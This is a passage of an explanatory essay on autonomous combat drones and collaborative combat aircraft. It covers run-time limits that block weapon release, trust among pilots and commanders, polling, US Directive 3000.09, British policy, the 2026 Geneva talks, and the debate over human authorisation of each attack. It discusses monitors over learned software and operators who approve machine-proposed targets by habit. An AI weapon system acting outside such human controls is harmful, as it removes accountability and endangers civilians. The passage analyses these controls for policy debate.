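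Limits can also conflict. Climbing to avoid a hill may take the drone into the fighter's path, and turning back at the edge of its permitted area may bring it within range of a missile battery. Designers have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, and test the limits together as well as separately.

Run-time limits can restrict weapons as well as flying. A simple program can block a weapon release outside an approved area, after a permission has expired or while the link is down, even if the learned software recommends it. The program has more difficulty determining whether the target is an enemy. The Tornado met all the criteria in the Patriot's computer, so a monitor that checked only those criteria would have allowed the launch.

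## Who accepts unmanned combat aircraft, and on what terms

A program can block a weapon release outside an approved area, but somebody has to approve the area and trust the drone inside it. Pilots must be willing to fly beside armed drones, commanders must be willing to send them, and the public must tolerate them. Governments decide who may release a weapon. Satisfying one group can make it harder to satisfy another. For example, a commander may want a drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its radio, but most people reject something similar in opinion polls.

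### Pilots, operators and troops on the ground

A fighter pilot's most immediate worries are that a drone might collide with him, fire at the wrong aircraft or take up too much of his attention. Pilots are probably more accepting when they can choose what to hand over, judging by Vogl and colleagues' experiment with Army aviators. A good record also helps, as it did with Auto GCAS, but the CCAs have only just begun to build one.

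DARPA tried to measure trust more directly in the programme that led to the X-62A dogfights. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted an L-29 jet trainer with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical responses, to help gauge how much he trusted the software. The pilot's behaviour is probably better evidence, because physical strain also affects these responses. He trusts a drone too little to benefit from it if he watches it constantly, and too much if he never looks.

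Macdonald and Schneider (2019), in *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, surveyed more than 400 American service members who direct air strikes in support of ground forces. They generally preferred crewed aircraft to remotely piloted ones, especially when friendly troops were in danger. Remotely piloted aircraft are also flown by people, so distrust of autonomy alone cannot explain this preference. Having the pilot overhead seems to have mattered to them. Troops may therefore feel easier about a drone if the pilot directing it is in a fighter nearby, although the survey did not test that arrangement.

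Operators of today's armed drones often feel that outsiders misunderstand their work. In *RPAS* (remotely piloted air system, meaning the aircraft, its crew and its ground station), a paper for the Royal Air Force's journal, Killeen and Jordan reject the idea that remote operators are playing a dehumanised video game. They argue that operators should be as accountable as aircrew who release weapons from a crewed aircraft. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 1,000 US Air Force drone operators, and about 4% reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder. This gives some support to Killeen and Jordan's rejection of the video game comparison, because people who felt they were playing a game would be unlikely to report such symptoms, but it doesn't show how carefully operators choose targets.

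### Commanders

American defence leaders want many more drones. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to bring together military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

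Commanders value autonomy for its speed and reach. A drone that needs an operator's approval at the last moment cannot complete its attack once the enemy has jammed its radio. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how Ukraine dealt with this problem when it attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone's software could adjust its path and finish the attack if it lost their signal.

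The commander also has to predict what the drone will do, because he will have to answer for it. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks, which scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The drones may find other vehicles there that the commander never considered. If they attack one unlawfully, it is unclear whether he is responsible, since he approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

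A commander can reduce this uncertainty by giving the drones a smaller area and less time, but they will then miss more of the tanks. Autonomy is therefore easiest to accept in simple surroundings, such as open sea or an air defence zone that civilian aircraft have left, and a commander has most reason to refuse it in a town.

### What the public supports depends on the question

In March 2013 Gallup asked Americans whether their government should use drones to launch air strikes against suspected terrorists. When the suspects were in other countries, 65% said yes. Support fell to 41% for suspects who were US citizens living abroad, 25% for suspects in the United States, and 13% for suspects who were US citizens in the United States. Every version of the question specified drones, so people were mostly responding to the suspects' citizenship and location.

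Sarah Kreps (2014), in *Flying Under the Radar*, pointed out that poll questions about drone strikes take for granted that the targets are terrorists and the strikes are lawful, both of which critics dispute. In her survey experiment, support fell when the question raised doubts about compliance with international law. A government that relies on the headline poll figure may lose that support if a strike hits a wedding party.

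Weapons that choose their own targets are much less popular. In an Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, published in 2021, 61% opposed them and 21% supported them. About two-thirds of those opposed thought that machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said that such weapons would be unaccountable. Opponents of the weapons commissioned the poll, but its question was fairly neutral and explained how these weapons differ from drones whose targets people select.

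This opposition can change. Michael Horowitz (2016) found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) tested several possible reasons for opposition and found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity mattered. A safety record or one well-publicised disaster could therefore change many minds.

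Neither kind of poll describes a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) very well, because no pilot flies it remotely with a stick and it is not supposed to choose whom to kill. People's answers would probably depend on which of these facts the question mentioned first.

Killeen and Jordan blame some of the hostility on the word "drone", which can suggest that no human is involved, and they think the armed forces might do better to adopt the word and explain it than to insist on acronyms. However, PytlikZillig and colleagues varied the name in a survey (*A Drone by Any Other Name*, 2018) and found that support depended on what the drones were for and who was using them, but not on what they were called. An air force is likely to gain more by publishing its rules on weapon release than by changing its vocabulary.

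### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. People can also exercise judgement when they test a weapon, choose its area and time limits, and order its use. According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that it had left "appropriate" vague on purpose, because the right amount of judgement varies with the situation.

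The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Special approval by senior officials | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group; software may find, track and rank targets and time the shot | Not needed | A pilot picks one flight of enemy fighters, and the drone decides when to launch |
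| Operator-supervised autonomous | Software, while an operator can step in and stop it | Needed, except for some defensive uses against equipment | A ship's guns fire at incoming missiles while a sailor watches |
| Other autonomous | Software, with no further action by an operator | Needed, unless the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and used only against equipment | A drone searches an area and attacks any tank it finds |

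Where special approval is needed, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before it enters service. They check, among other things, that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or request instructions. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. This could become a heavy burden if engineers revise the software every few weeks, although the directive also requires proof that they can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour.

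Another provision, similar in aim to PACT, requires the controls to show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

Unlike the 2012 version, the 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, because a drone that began choosing new targets after losing its link would no longer qualify as one.

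The deputy secretary of defense can waive the special review for urgent military need, and defensive weapons that protect deployed drones under an operator's supervision are exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the procedure but imposed no major new limits.

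Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites the directive for the claim that a human operator has always been "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack. The directive does not require this. The think tank CSIS had already made this point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

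The Air Force's rule that only a human may release a CCA's weapon is therefore stricter than the directive. It is also easier to change. Just Security notes that some weapons can already carry out a whole attack alone, and that only policy requires their users to approve it. If the same is true of a CCA, the Air Force could give the aircraft more authority without modifying it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that, so the terms of the 2023 text may not last. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends broadening the rules to treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a single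 weapon system. That would be sensible, because software that draws up a target list can affect who dies as much as software that guides a missile.

Congress may put some of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require ways to stop a weapon and take manual control, records of how it selected targets, and a central collection of data on failures and near misses. The targeting records would be especially valuable, because without them an investigator may be unable to tell whether the operator or the software made a mistake. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy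 and Oyer, 2026) connects that phrase with a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. The draft also urges the department to use these technologies as much as it can.

### British policy and the talks in Geneva

Britain's position is similar. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 instructions on AI as requiring "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be either real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so the policy does not guarantee that a person will approve each attack.

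In its 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined. A definition would help outsiders check whether Britain was keeping to its policy, but it might restrict weapons the Ministry of Defence has not yet thought of.

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus. In October 2026, 50 states led by Ireland asked the treaty's next review conference to start negotiations on binding rules. Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that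 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to these words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

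The states at the UN talks agreed to produce something by 2028, but not that it would be binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the agreement a "significant achievement" but concedes that it could also be seen as falling short. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports the outcome as a failure to agree on rules. Stanciuc's description seems closer, because any member can still veto a binding agreement in 2028.

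Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Such a treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, which would probably include those building the most capable drones. But it might make some weapons harder for them to export or to use alongside allies.

### Should a person authorise every attack?

People who want a human to authorise each attack usually argue that a person can judge its context, has time to do so, and can be held responsible for the result. Their opponents dispute all three claims, each of which is much stronger for some attacks than for others.

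The laws of war do require judgements of context. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula defines what is excessive. A person may also have information that the software lacks, such as news that a ceasefire began an hour ago. But a drone operator may see only a blurred picture and the label "hostile", which is little more than the Patriot crew had when they shot down the Tornado.

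Being present does not guarantee good judgement either. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, but he begins with his own Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. As his title suggests, exhausted people can shoot the wrong people even when they can see the battlefield for themselves. A human decision is therefore most valuable when the person is rested and well informed.

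Whether a pilot has enough time to judge a target depends on the engagement. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, close a gap of 60 kilometres in 100 seconds. That may be enough for a pilot to judge one target. If four drones each present a target at once, he has 25 seconds for each, while still flying his own aircraft. He has no time to judge anything when a missile is six seconds away, which is why many countries let ships' guns fire at incoming missiles automatically. But a missile has nobody on board, so the case for automatic defence does not justify automatic attacks on vehicles or people.

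Planned attacks on ground targets can usually wait for a human check. However, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington warned that software may produce targets faster than people can check them. Commanders could slow the software down or employ more people to check targets. If they do neither, the shortage of time is their choice and a poor argument for removing the human check.

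The claim about responsibility looks the strongest of the three, because nobody can punish a machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that it might also be unfair to punish anyone else, since neither the programmer nor the commander would control what a truly autonomous weapon did. An operator's authorisation seems to solve this problem by identifying someone to hold responsible. But Madeleine Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to a complicated system may take the blame for failures he could hardly have prevented. An operator who had ten seconds to decide and misleading information would be in that position.

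It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each person controlled. The operator would answer for ignoring clear evidence, the commander would answer for giving the operator too many drones or too little time, and the officials who approved the weapon would answer for its known faults. This would require good records and a determination to investigate senior people as well as the operator.

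Habit can undermine all three claims. Suppose a computer proposes 1,000 attacks and 990 of them are right. An operator who approves everything will be right 99% of the time. If he spends 30 seconds checking each proposal, he will work for more than eight hours to find at most ten mistakes, and many people would stop looking. An operator who catches only two of the ten approves eight wrong attacks, six more than a careful operator who catches eight. An air force cannot know how much protection its operators' approval provides until it measures how many wrong proposals they reject, which it could do by deliberately including some in exercises.

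### If machines make fewer mistakes

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) argues that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't have to shoot first to save themselves and don't feel fear or a desire for revenge. If he is right, requiring a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths, so the argument deserves a serious answer.

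One answer is that Arkin's comparison leaves out the best alternative, which is software checked by a person. Suppose people working alone choose the wrong target in 3% of attacks and software does so in 1%. A person who checks the software and catches half its mistakes would reduce the figure to 0.5%. The software's lower error rate is then a reason to use it, but not to remove the person. This answer fails if the person approves by habit, or rejects so many correct proposals that the delay causes more deaths than the checks prevent.

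The number of wrong targets hit depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. An air force that makes 100 attacks with a 3% error rate hits three wrong targets. If cheaper and safer weapons lead it to make 1,000 attacks with a 1% error rate, it hits ten. Killeen and Jordan, who defend remotely piloted aircraft, accept that the availability of these aircraft has probably led to far more strikes on individuals than there would have been without them.

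Software can also repeat a mistake across a whole fleet. If one tired pilot misidentifies a bus, the next may not, but 100 drones running the same program may all misidentify the same kind of bus. An enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it. Error rates from tests are therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform in war, when the enemy is trying to make it fail.

Some opponents would reject even autonomous weapons that never made a mistake, because they believe that only a person should decide to take a life. A person who approves every proposal without reading it hardly satisfies this principle, so these opponents too should want evidence that operators really make the decisions.

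In 2002, Robert Taylor of the Cognitive Cockpit project argued that people should decide the aims and intended effects of force, which leaves room for machines to work out how to achieve them. Under this approach, human control does not depend on a person approving every shot. This suits fast engagements, because a person can choose the aim before the shooting starts. Choosing the aim also makes that person think about the purpose of the attack, which they may never do if they only answer requests for approval.

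The difficulty is deciding how broad an aim can be. "Destroy that flight of four fighters" leaves the drone to decide little except timing and tactics. "Keep enemy aircraft out of this valley" states an aim and an intended effect just as clearly, but the drone must decide which aircraft are enemies. Directive 3000.09 distinguishes the two orders because, under its definitions, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group that an operator can select, but a type of aircraft is not. A CCA that attacked under the second order without further approval would count as an autonomous weapon.
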